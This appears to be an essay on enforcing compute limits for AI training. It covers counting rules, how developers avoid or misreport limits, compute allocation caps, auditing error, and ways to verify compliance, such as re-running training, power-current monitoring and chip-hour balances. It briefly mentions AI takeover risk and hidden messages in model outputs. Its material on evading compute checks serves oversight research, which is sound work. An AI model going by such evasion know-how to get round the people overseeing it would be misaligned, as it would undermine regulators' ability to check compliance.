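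Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little avoision under the Act had been documented when they wrote, so they rely partly on precedents from other areas of law. In one, Chrysler imported a vehicle as a passenger car to avoid a tax on light trucks, then removed the rear seats so that the vehicle would count as a light truck under less demanding environmental rules. Precedents like this make avoision of a compute limit plausible, but they can't show how common it would be.

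The developer in the invented programme could make a similar switch. It could treat the older model and the new one as two models under the limit, with totals of 6.0 and 6.2, and then as one model under another part of the agreement, to avoid repeating a safety assessment. The agreement can prevent this by using the same definition of a model throughout.

The 8.7 figure is also lawful if the agreement allows developers to subtract purchased credits from a model's total. The developer has used a right the parties gave it, and the parties are at fault if they wanted to restrict the size of individual models.

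To fix the definition, the parties could count compute by default, specify that reused weights count whether or not they were released, and compare the gross total with the limit. Yew and colleagues recommend technical standards for cases the main text leaves unclear, such as how to count FLOP when a developer spreads training over many devices. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the EU threshold twice a year, and the parties could review the definition as often to keep up with new techniques.

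The date a repair takes effect also matters because, as Erben and colleagues point out, changing a definition during training could upset the plans of a provider that relied on the old one. If the parties decided to count reused weights halfway through the 4.0 of continued pre-training, the invented model would already be at 8.0 before its data and reinforcement learning, and the developer could not finish it as planned. Applying new definitions only to runs that start after the parties publish them would be fairer, but it would also give developers a reason to start runs early, so the parties should keep the notice period short.

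A developer can choose the favourable end of an estimate even when everyone agrees on the definition. Erben and colleagues report that the hardware and architecture methods differ by an average factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some gaps are much larger. They also cite earlier work that found differences of up to a factor of two. If the two estimates for the cumulative total were 9.7 and 19.4, the developer could submit the 9.7 and appear to comply. An inspector who received both would see that the result depended on the method. Erben and colleagues propose taking either the geometric mean, here 13.7, or the harmonic mean, here 12.9, and both would exceed the limit.

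Whether the developer has committed a breach depends on what it knew and what the agreement allowed. The Commission's margin depends on the provider's "best judgement". If the developer's own records pointed to 13.7, a report of 10.6 would be within the margin and hard to call a breach. A report of 9.7 would be outside it, and the developer could not honestly claim to believe that figure was accurate enough. If the developer had no good records and submitted 9.7 in good faith, the fault would lie mainly with the agreement, which let it choose a method without measuring its compute.

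The parties could solve this by agreeing on the method before training starts. They would specify which mean of the two estimates to use and compare the top of the error range with the limit. Yew and colleagues warn that decentralised training could give a developer a reasonable excuse for not knowing that it had passed the EU threshold. An agreement that limits training compute could require developers to measure compute at every site and assign a high default figure to any site without records.

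A false declaration is different because the developer knows the figure is wrong. Suppose the agreement uses the cumulative rule and the developer's records show 6.0 for the older model. If the developer declares only 2.0, the declared total falls to 9.7. If it claims to have started from scratch and omits the older run, the declared total falls to 7.7. In both cases, the developer breaches the limit by training the model and commits a second breach by misreporting the compute.

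Under the EU threshold, the developer would breach the rules by failing to notify the Commission, not by training the model. A provider can argue that its model presents no systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission can reverse a decision to accept that argument if it later learns that the provider's information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

A clear definition makes lying easier to prove, though it can't prevent it. If the agreement is vague about whether the compute used to train reused weights counts, a developer that declares 6.2 can claim to have read it differently. Once the agreement explicitly counts that compute, the same declaration is false, and an inspector only needs to prove that the developer started from the older weights and knew it.

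## Counting a company's compute by use

The older weights, teacher model and abandoned branches in the invented programme caused disputes because the agreement had to assign compute to one model. An agreement could instead count all the computation a company's chips do in a given period, sort it by purpose and cap the share that goes to making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen set out a plan of this kind in November 2026 for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

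Under the plan, AI companies would regularly publish reports on how they use their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures. Dean and Larsen call these reports verified compute allocation disclosures. Companies would then move compute from capabilities research, which makes AI more capable, to other uses such as serving customers and safety research. Dean and Larsen published the plan quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they are not very confident in any particular detail.

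### From a log to a disclosure

For every job, a company's log would record the chip type, the chip-hours, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, it would also record the code and datasets, any AI agent that started the job and any further jobs that it started. For customer use, it would also record the model, the number of tokens, whether the exchange feeds into training and, unless the company had agreed not to keep it, the transcript.

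After converting the hours to equivalent hours on a reference chip, the company would classify the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. It would also estimate idle compute, which covers downtime, spare chips kept in case others fail, and new equipment not yet in use. Including idle compute lets the categories add up to the company's whole stock of chips, so any shortfall needs an explanation.

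Finally, the company would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, for example, 30 projects it had not labelled as capabilities research, chosen in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute for projects with other labels had really gone to capabilities research, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project about 96 per cent of the time. If only 2 per cent had, the chance would be about 45 per cent. Readers would still have to recognise any mislabelling from the company's own description.

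Dean and Larsen want false statements to carry penalties. They suggest first putting the disclosure in the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53, then moving it as soon as possible to financial reports or a regulation with real liability.

### The example and the 15 per cent cap

Dean and Larsen illustrate the plan with an invented company, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

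| Use of compute | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **100%** |
| Capabilities research plus customer use that feeds training | 66% | 20% |

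The 2 per cent must be separate from the 19 per cent for serving customers, because the first column would otherwise total only 98 per cent. The 1 per cent in the second column is Dean and Larsen's 20 per cent for capabilities overall minus their 19 per cent for capabilities research.

The example uses a 20 per cent cap, but Dean and Larsen's main estimate is for a stricter cap of 15 per cent from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this cap would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. By "intelligence explosion" they mean a period of very fast progress in which AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. They think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place, such as an international agreement.

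A rough calculation suggests the estimate is plausible. Moving from 66 to 15 per cent cuts the compute for capabilities by a factor of 4.4. In Gan's illustration, research speed doubles when compute quadruples, so this cut would slightly more than halve the speed. Work that would have taken 11 months would then take about 23, a delay of about a year. The 11 months is consistent with the current baseline scenario of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which according to the newsletter *AI #194* puts the intelligence explosion in 2027. If the explosion were five years away, the same cap would delay it by much longer, provided that the cap held and speed depended on compute as in Gan's illustration.

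### What companies would no longer have to trace

Counting by use records each chip-hour once, in the period when the chip ran. If a developer starts from an older model of its own, earlier disclosures already include the compute used to develop that model, so nobody has to decide how much of it the new model inherits. The method also doesn't require anyone to decide where one model ends and another begins.

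The method also covers work that limits on individual models tend to miss. A company would count its own compute for distillation, synthetic data, reward models, failed runs and small experiments as capabilities research. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, so a limit on those runs would leave out most of the work that a capabilities cap restricts.

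In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that this wider coverage is important because researchers can keep improving their algorithms if an agreement only delays large training runs. The unused improvements build up into what he calls a software overhang, which could cause a sudden burst of progress when the runs resume. Other companies or states could also steal the improvements before then.

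However, a cap on a company's research does not limit the size of any one model. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100 chips and can use 20 per cent of them for capabilities work. Over a year, that comes to about 175 million H100-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation in a 16-bit format, this is enough to train a single model with about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, 25 times a limit of 10^25. Parties worried about very large models would need a separate per-model limit, along with a rule on inheritance.

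### What counts as capabilities research

Counting by use classifies compute by the purpose of the research, not by where a model came from. Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as compute with any positive effect on capabilities, even if the same work improves safety. It includes training more capable models, generating or filtering data, experiments to improve algorithms, and the company's own use of AI to support such work. But they define non-capabilities research as research with "minimal" side effects on capabilities, so a project that slightly improves capabilities would fit both definitions.

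They accept that the boundary is hard to define but argue that its exact position matters little, as long as nobody can use the non-capabilities share for work that greatly improves capabilities. That condition is hard to meet, and errors matter more as the cap gets tighter. If the company in the example misclassified 5 per cent of its compute as safety research, its true capabilities share without a cap would be 71 per cent instead of 66, an increase of about 8 per cent. Under a 15 per cent cap, the same error would raise the share from 15 to 20 per cent, an increase of a third.

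In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a way to avoid much of this classification. Companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capabilities research. The project assumes that most research will mix safety and capabilities, and that a regulator who knows less than the company will struggle to separate them. Auditors would therefore mainly check that the company had published the results and code from its safety compute. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay for all of that research but share the benefits with its competitors.

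Publication could make safety experiments less useful, because a company may leave out its best algorithms to avoid revealing them. The proposal would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and the safety minimum would start at about 5 per cent. Even with publication, the proposal's modelling assumes that the full 25 per cent for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of direct capabilities research. That would double the effective capabilities share, from 5 to 10 per cent.

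### Compute used outside the company

A company can also benefit from chips that do not appear in its own disclosure. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and uses 15,000 of them, or 15 per cent, for capabilities. If it also buys training data that a supplier generates on another 10,000 chips, 25,000 of the 110,000 chips involved, or about 23 per cent, are used for its capabilities, although the company's own figures correctly show 15 per cent.

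Lifland raises a related problem with companies that use another company's AI models for their research. The supplier would record the work as serving customers, and the customer might record nothing. Since the supplier's log identifies each account, an agreement could require suppliers to report heavy use by AI developers and count it toward the customer's capabilities total. The same chip-hours would have to be subtracted from the supplier's total to keep the shares consistent.

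Under the AI Futures Project's August proposal, companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their own customers' exchanges. The November plan lets a company train on those exchanges, or on paraphrases of them, if it counts the compute that produced them as capabilities compute. In the uncapped example, about a tenth of customer use produces training data. If that share stayed the same after customer use grew to 52 per cent of the company's compute, about 5 per cent of its compute would produce training data, taking up a quarter of the 20 per cent cap.

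This rule needs a provision for delay, because a company could report an exchange as ordinary customer use, keep it and train on it six months later. The company could then correct the old report or count the exchange's compute in the period when the training takes place. Counting it in the later period is better for enforcing a cap, because a correction would come too late to change what the company did in the earlier period.

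### A share or a fixed amount

A cap on the share of compute a company uses for capabilities work permits more of that work as the company buys chips. With 100,000 chips, a 20 per cent cap permits the company to use the equivalent of 20,000 chips for capabilities, rising to 40,000 if it doubles its fleet.

According to Mreža's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, the world's AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the company in the example grew at that rate, 20 per cent of its fleet after one year would be as much compute as 66 per cent was before the cap. To keep capabilities compute constant, the share would have to fall from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent over the year. The cap would still slow the company, since without it the company could use 66 per cent of the larger fleet, 3.3 times as much as the cap allows, but it would not hold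 research at its old level.

An agreement could set the cap in chip-hours instead. A cap equivalent to 20,000 H100 chips running continuously would be 6.7 million H100-hours every two weeks, however many chips the company bought. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* takes this approach, with a hard cap on a company's total research compute as the first of several layers of restrictions. The table compares a fixed cap with a share.

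| Company's fleet | Chips permitted by a 20% share | Chips permitted by a fixed cap | Chips permitted by the lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 200,000 chips | 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 20,000 chips | 4,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 |

A fixed cap would let the smallest company use all its chips for capabilities and so catch up with larger rivals, which may be acceptable if the aim is to slow the leading companies. A limit set as a share of each company's compute slows every company by a similar proportion. It may also be easier to negotiate, because each company can publish its figures without revealing how many chips it owns. Applying the lower of the two limits would stop large companies from raising their limit by adding chips and would still restrict small ones, but auditors would have to know how many chips every company has.

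A share also depends on what the total includes. If 7,000 of the 100,000 chips are idle, a 20 per cent cap permits 20,000 chips for capabilities when idle chips count toward the total, and 18,600 when they do not. Counting idle chips would reward a company for keeping old chips it had no use for. An agreement based on shares should therefore base the cap on compute in use and require companies to report idle compute separately.

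### How much error auditing would leave

Dean and Larsen do not think basic logging and auditing would be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong incentive to evade it. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even with that incentive. This estimate applies only to the system with the additional measures, and it does not appear to have been tested on a real company's records.

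An agreement would also have to specify what the 6 per cent is a percentage of. Suppose a company declares that it spends 15 per cent of its compute on capabilities research, which is exactly the cap. If the 6 per cent refers to the company's total compute, the true share could be as high as 21 per cent, or 40 per cent more than the cap allows. If it refers to the declared figure, the true share would be at most 15.9 per cent. To be sure of complying, the company would have to declare no more than 9 per cent in the first case and about 14 per cent in the second.

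Dean and Larsen worry most about outside compute and misclassified research, two problems that can arise without anyone lying. They want companies to state explicitly in each disclosure that neither problem exists. Executives would then check more carefully, because a careless omission would become a false statement.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objects that checking only broad totals, such as the ratio of training to inference, is not enough. Dean and Larsen's plan partly answers this because auditors would have a log of the individual jobs behind each published percentage. The auditors would need access from inside the company, though, because a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out.

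### Objections to the cap

Some critics would wait for clearer evidence of danger before imposing caps. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the drawbacks, and they worry that governments would regulate badly. Fist and Khan's think tank, the Institute for Progress, would first set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes severely risky. A company would get incentives to move compute to safer work or to serving customers only after it passed one of these thresholds. Fist and colleagues favour voluntary publication of information about general AI progress and would limit legal requirements mainly to risk management, so they might not support requiring companies to disclose how they allocate compute.

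Lifland replies that conditional restrictions need the same records. If a company passes a threshold and has to stop some of its research, an auditor must be able to tell whether the company has stopped that research on all its chips. This is a good argument for building the accounting system early, but it doesn't settle whether a cap should start in January 2027.

Others fear that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that limits on compute would erase a good part of the US lead but probably not all of it. Leading US companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. If they cut the share they use for capabilities from 66 to 15 per cent and Chinese companies stayed at 66, the US advantage in capabilities compute would shrink to about 3.6 times. Chinese companies also learn from US models and methods,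 so slower US progress would leave them less to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if US development stopped completely, so a domestic cap could give the United States only limited time.

The spare compute could also make a later acceleration more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes this objection to the AI Futures Project's earlier plan for a US–China agreement that would pause software progress while the stock of chips grew. The objection also applies to a cap, because a company that raised capabilities work from 15 back to 66 per cent of its compute would immediately have 4.4 times as much compute for that work. If its fleet had also grown 3.3-fold, the increase would be about 14.5-fold. The AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to address this risk in an international agreement,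 but considers it less important for domestic rules.

The AI Futures Project also criticizes a constant share because it gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. Extra time would be more valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI systems can help with safety research. The project would measure capabilities regularly and tighten the allocations if progress was too fast. *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has suggested one possible measure, the perplexity of its base models, which shows how poorly a model predicts text. Falling perplexity would show that models were improving even if the company had stayed within its cap.

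Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that if companies agree on a cap among themselves, US courts could treat the deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing antitrust exemptions give only partial protection. A company could avoid that problem by adopting a cap on its own, and Dean and Larsen hope that verified disclosures would encourage others to follow. A cap required by law would not depend on competitors choosing to limit themselves.

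## Checking a declared total and finding what is missing

An inspector who receives a declared total must check whether the figure is correct for the runs it covers and whether the developer has left any out. Erben and colleagues treat these as separate tasks that need different methods. Good records of one training run do not reveal another run in a different building, and a complete list of runs can still contain wrong figures.

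### Checking the declared figure

An inspector can start by comparing the hardware and architecture estimates for the same run. The European Commission could do this now, because the AI Act requires providers to document their training compute, training time and energy use, and the Commission can ask for the numbers behind each estimate. Erben and colleagues would treat the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance if they differed by more than a factor of ten. Smaller gaps are hard to interpret, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two.

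Allowing estimates to differ by a factor of ten is too loose for enforcing a limit. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, estimates of 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 for the same total would pass, although the higher one is five times the limit. An agreement could require developers to explain much smaller gaps, but even a close match proves little if the developer supplied false inputs that are consistent with each other.

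Electricity use gives a third estimate, and the power company can supply the reading. The inspector would first subtract the electricity used for cooling and other equipment. An H100 draws at most about 700 watts. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, so its chips would use up to 4.9 gigawatt-hours. If the developer declared only 4 million H100-hours, those hours would account for at most 2.8 gigawatt-hours, and the developer would have to explain a higher reading. Electricity use doesn't reveal the number format or the utilisation, so one reading is consistent with a range of FLOP totals.

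An itemised account gives an inspector more places to look for contradictions. If the developer in the invented programme left out the older model it started from, the total alone might look plausible. In an itemised account, the developer would have to state where the starting weights came from, and the inspector could compare that entry with the model files. The entries should also match records the developer keeps for other reasons, such as bills and job schedules. For example, the programme's 4 × 10^24 FLOP of continued pre-training would take about 2.8 million H100-hours, and the schedule should contain jobs of that size.

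When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, the company has its own records of how many chips the developer used, for how long and with what network. Multiplying the chip-hours by the chips' peak speed and an assumed utilisation gives an upper bound on the developer's training compute. Cloud companies already collect much of this data. Getting legal access to it is harder, because about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest that the EU could start by encouraging developers to request the records voluntarily. The records are weaker evidence when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group.

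### Re-running part of the work

An inspector can get stronger evidence by repeating part of the training. The developer saves checkpoints during the run and gives the inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. Later, the inspector picks some intervals between checkpoints at random. For each interval, a computer that both sides accept loads the earlier checkpoint, runs the declared code on the declared data and compares the result with the later checkpoint. Chips don't always add numbers in the same order, which can slightly change the result, so both sides have to agree on how large a difference to accept.

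Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals of equal size and the developer has misdescribed 50 of them. Re-running 60 intervals would use 6 per cent of the run's compute and would include at least one misdescribed interval about 96 per cent of the time. If the developer had misdescribed only 10, the chance would fall to about 46 per cent.

Re-running the first interval can also reveal whether training began from random numbers or from an older model. The method can't uncover abandoned runs or show how much compute went into generating the training data.

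*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* applies the same idea to whole data centres. The inspector would choose past records at random, and the developer would enter them into a secure computer that outputs only a result in an agreed format. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), the start-up Amodo Design is developing re-running to confirm that a data centre is using an approved model and not training a new one. There appears to be no published test of the method on a full-scale training run.

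Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace some re-running. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves a particular model produced a particular reply. *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes the company as saying such proofs could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements". A developer that declared how many tokens it had generated for training could use these proofs to support its log.

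The proofs still take a lot of chip time. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model with about 17 billion active parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second, and that proving takes about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary inference. At that rate, proving 10 trillion generated tokens would take about 25 million H100-hours, more than three times as many as a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Proving a random thousandth of the tokens would take about 25,000 H100-hours.

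FlashProve covers inference, not training. It can confirm that a declared reply came from the declared model, but it can't show that the chips did nothing else.

### Looking for undeclared runs

Under the EU threshold, the Commission mainly needs to find models that are on the European market without a notification. A limit also covers unreleased models, so inspectors have to look for the chips that could train them.

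A chip register lists who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes the AI Futures Project's plan for a US–China agreement, under which chip factories, buyers and data centres would all register and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips. No such international register appears to exist yet.

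The United States has considered a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for exported advanced chips. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in 2026 and that the Senate's annual defence bill included a version of it. Tracking would help keep a register up to date, but rival states may refuse it. According to Free Times, China distrusts Western verification technology, and Nvidia faced a rebuke in 2025 after US lawmakers suggested tracking chips and disabling them remotely.

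Even small gaps in a register could matter. If a country had a million H100s and its register missed 1 per cent of them, the 10,000 missing chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

Regulators can also look for large clusters directly. Erben and colleagues suggest mapping known clusters and their owners using company announcements, compulsory reports and chip sales. Meta, for example, announced that it was buying 350,000 H100s. Satellite images, energy data and intelligence could reveal undeclared clusters, though Erben and colleagues would reserve the more intrusive monitoring for high-risk actors under suspicion. They expect the work to be manageable because few organisations own clusters large enough for the runs that concern the EU.

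How easily inspectors can find a cluster depends on the limit. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by members of a research group that studied a pause, concedes that training a small model on a single computer may be impossible to detect. But a model well beyond the current frontier would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and its developer would have to deceive the world about their use throughout. This is a good argument for limits near the frontier, but a much weaker one for a limit of 10^25 FLOP, which about 3,250 H100s could reach in 90 days, or about 800 in a year.

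Reporting rules also need to match the limit. The 2023 US executive order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, which is about 100,000 H100s. A cluster about one-thirtieth that size could reach a limit of 10^25 FLOP within 90 days, so listing every cluster capable of this would have required a threshold about thirty times lower.

Whistleblowers can help with both tasks. They may know that a training run used unregistered chips, or that managers told staff to leave an item out of the accounts. They can also supply evidence of intent, which an inspector needs to tell a deliberately false declaration from an honest mistake. The EU's whistleblower directive already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but Erben and colleagues leave open whether this protection is enough. Staff can only report what they know, and in some countries reporting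 a secret government project would be too dangerous. Free Times reports that researchers at RAND, a US think tank, want at least six layers of verification, including whistleblower protection, interviews with staff and intelligence.

Inspectors with access to a finished model can also estimate its training compute from its performance by using scaling laws in reverse. This method suits rough spot checks, but better training data can inflate the estimate. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos used, a developer whose better data cut its model's error by 5 per cent would appear to have used about 41 per cent more compute than it did. Distillation and reinforcement learning could distort the estimate further.

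### What power measurements can show

Power data can show what chips are doing as well as where they are. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tested whether the electric current flowing to an AI chip distinguishes training from other work. Kimpson recorded the current during 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training, using a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable.

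Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to recordings of idling and inference only, so the method needed no examples of forbidden work. The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches that contained training, including training he had disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, continuous monitoring detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

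These are impressive results for an early test, but a data centre would be much harder to monitor. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The per-chip rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, and inspectors could choose to respond only to patterns that persisted or appeared on many chips at once. Even so, they would need a much lower rate.

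The test also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out idle time, inspectors would notice the problem because the monitor raises alarms almost continuously whenever the chip is idle. But if the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor may later classify training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors should therefore supervise the recording, choose the work that goes into it and repeat it at unannounced times.

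Electrical current alone doesn't give a FLOP total. Kimpson's test checks whether a chip is training, which would be enough if training were banned on that chip. Under a limit, many chips may lawfully train, and inspectors need to know how much training they do. Inference that generates training data might also look like ordinary customer use, even if a counting rule includes it in the total. Lui (2026) says in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that checking a FLOP cap on training is arguably more demanding than confirming that chips run only approved models. But a cap lets some training continue.

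Other instruments would have a similar limitation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* proposes fitting existing data centres with power meters and network monitors that detect tampering and send their readings to inspectors. These instruments would record energy use and communication between chips, but not the content of the computation.

### The chip-hour balance

An inspector can combine these methods in a balance for all the chips on the register:

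Available chip-hours = declared training + declared inference + idle time + remainder

The remainder is the unexplained time. If a company has 100,000 H100s and the balance covers 90 days, it has 216 million chip-hours available, which it might divide as follows.

| Use | H100-hours (millions) | Share | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training | 43.2 | 20% | Job logs and re-run samples |
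| Declared inference | 140.4 | 65% | Token logs, proofs and current measurements |
| Idle time | 21.6 | 10% | Power readings |
| Remainder | 10.8 | 5% | Further explanation from the company |
| **Available** | **216.0** | **100%** | Chip register |

With a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second and 40 per cent utilisation, the chips could perform:

100,000 × 7.776 × 10^6 seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

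The 5 per cent remainder is therefore about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a complete training run above a limit of 10^25. Failed jobs and gaps in the logs also produce a remainder, so its existence doesn't prove that such a run took place. But the inspector can't rule out a breach from the balance alone.

The remainder would have to be below about 3.3 per cent to rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP. The next table shows how this figure changes with company size and the limit over the same 90 days.

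| Company's fleet | Limit of 10^24 FLOP | Limit of 10^25 FLOP | Limit of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 3.3% | 33% | Out of reach |
| 100,000 H100s | 0.33% | 3.3% | 33% |
| 1,000,000 H100s | 0.03% | 0.33% | 3.3% |

Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a company with a million chips would have to account for all but about 0.33 per cent of its chip time. The requirement would be stricter if a hidden run used the chips more efficiently. At 60 per cent utilisation, the most that the company with 100,000 chips could safely leave unaccounted for would fall to about 2.2 per cent.

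Current estimates of auditing accuracy fall short of this. The 6 per cent error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve would be about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in the example, if it refers to all the company's compute. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* names three measures, at least one of which would have to work for its author to be confident that checks on inference would substantially slow training. The first is an assigned task that keeps chips or their memory busy and accounts for more than 95 per cent of their computation. The second is wiping memory every few minutes, and the third is re-running outputs strictly enough to leave almost no room for hidden messages. The author knew of no demonstration that met any of these standards. Accounting for 95 per cent of computation would still leave enough for a run above the limit in the example.

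A small unexplained remainder isn't enough to confirm a declared total either, because a company could list training under the wrong category. If 5% of the declared inference were really training, that would be about 10^25 FLOP of undeclared training, and the remainder wouldn't change. Inspectors therefore have to sample the declared categories as well as ask about unexplained time.

The timing of checks also matters. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes the main task of the International Atomic Energy Agency as the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. In a compute agreement, the significant quantity would be the compute needed for one training run at the limit. A balance every 90 days might reveal the diversion only after the run had finished.

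Weekly balances would give earlier warning of a fast run, since a run of 10^25 FLOP would use about 42 per cent of the company's chip time for a week. But a slow run could stay within the tolerance in every period. If the unexplained remainder were 1 per cent each quarter, it would add up to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. The inspector should carry the remainder forward from one balance to the next.

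### What each counting rule requires an inspector to see

The balance shows whether a company has accounted for its chips, but not whether it has assigned the compute to the right model. The inspector needs different evidence under each counting rule to check that assignment.

| What the rule includes or allows | Evidence the inspector needs | Who holds it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates only | Chip logs, number format, utilisation and checkpoints | Developer or cloud company | Confirming that the logs are genuine |
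| Generated data, including discarded samples | Inference logs with the model and number of tokens | Developer or data supplier | Finding batches missing from the log |
| Inherited weights | The origin of the starting weights and a list of earlier runs | Current and earlier developers | Missing records for older models |
| A teacher's training | The teacher's own training records | Often another developer | Cooperation from a competitor or another state |
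| Abandoned runs | Logs of every large job, including failures | Developer | Linking a job to a particular model |
| Exemption for safety training | Evidence of purpose, such as data, plans and tests before and after | Developer | Separating safety from general improvement |
| A combined total for related companies | Ownership lists, contracts and each company's total | Several companies | Informal cooperation |
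| Offsets and transfers | A shared register of gross totals, credits and sales | A body the parties appoint | Stopping two parties from using the same credit |

A rule that covers only weight updates is the easiest to check, since the evidence is on the developer's own chips and an inspector can re-run part of the training. The compute behind inherited weights is nearly as easy to check when the earlier developer has kept its records. Without those records, the inspector may be able to prove that a model was built from an earlier one, but not how much compute went into the earlier one.

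Checking a distilled model's total can require help from someone outside the inspected company. Suppose an American inspector finds that a model was distilled from a Chinese teacher model. Only the teacher's developer can show how much compute went into training the teacher, and it has little reason to reveal this to an inspector from a rival country. This is another reason for the student's total to include the compute used to run the teacher but not the compute used to train it.

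An inspector checking a safety exemption would have to examine logs, read plans and question staff. Offsets are much easier to check once the parties have a shared register.

### Assurance and secrecy

Each additional check on a state's training runs may give a rival strategically valuable information, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online publication on defence and foreign policy. The article considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor training runs above a threshold, without capping them. To confirm that a run was below the threshold, an inspector might want to know how many chips the other side had, how they were connected and how heavily it used them. The inspector could then also learn how fast the state could mobilise compute, which sites supported military work and how a leading developer organised its training.

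Summaries would also reveal information. A series of reports on total chip use could show how often a company ran large experiments, and gaps could show how reliable its chips were. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images and job advertisements, then store everything until better AI could extract more from it. Withholding details would reduce these risks but leave more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand further checks, which would expose more secrets.

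The article's remedy is "filterability", meaning that inspectors can receive evidence of compliance separately from everything else, and the inspected party can confirm what they collected and kept. To check a chip-hour balance this way, a secure computer could receive the complete logs, calculate the remainder and the tolerance for a fleet of that size, and report only whether the company had passed. The inspector would never learn how many chips the company owned. But according to the article, it is conjecture whether such a system could withstand a hostile state.

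Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think states can't verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They propose installing special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre, inspected by both sides, that could run agreed calculations on sensitive records without revealing them to either side. They designed the approach to work even if developers can train large models across many small sites and armed forces use the same chips for secret work.

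Some of this technology already exists in a weaker form. Confidential computing encrypts data while a chip processes it, and the chip can confirm which program it ran. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers it usable now on some recent Nvidia chips, for less sensitive work at a limited scale. For the most sensitive work, it expects data centres to need major security investment. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

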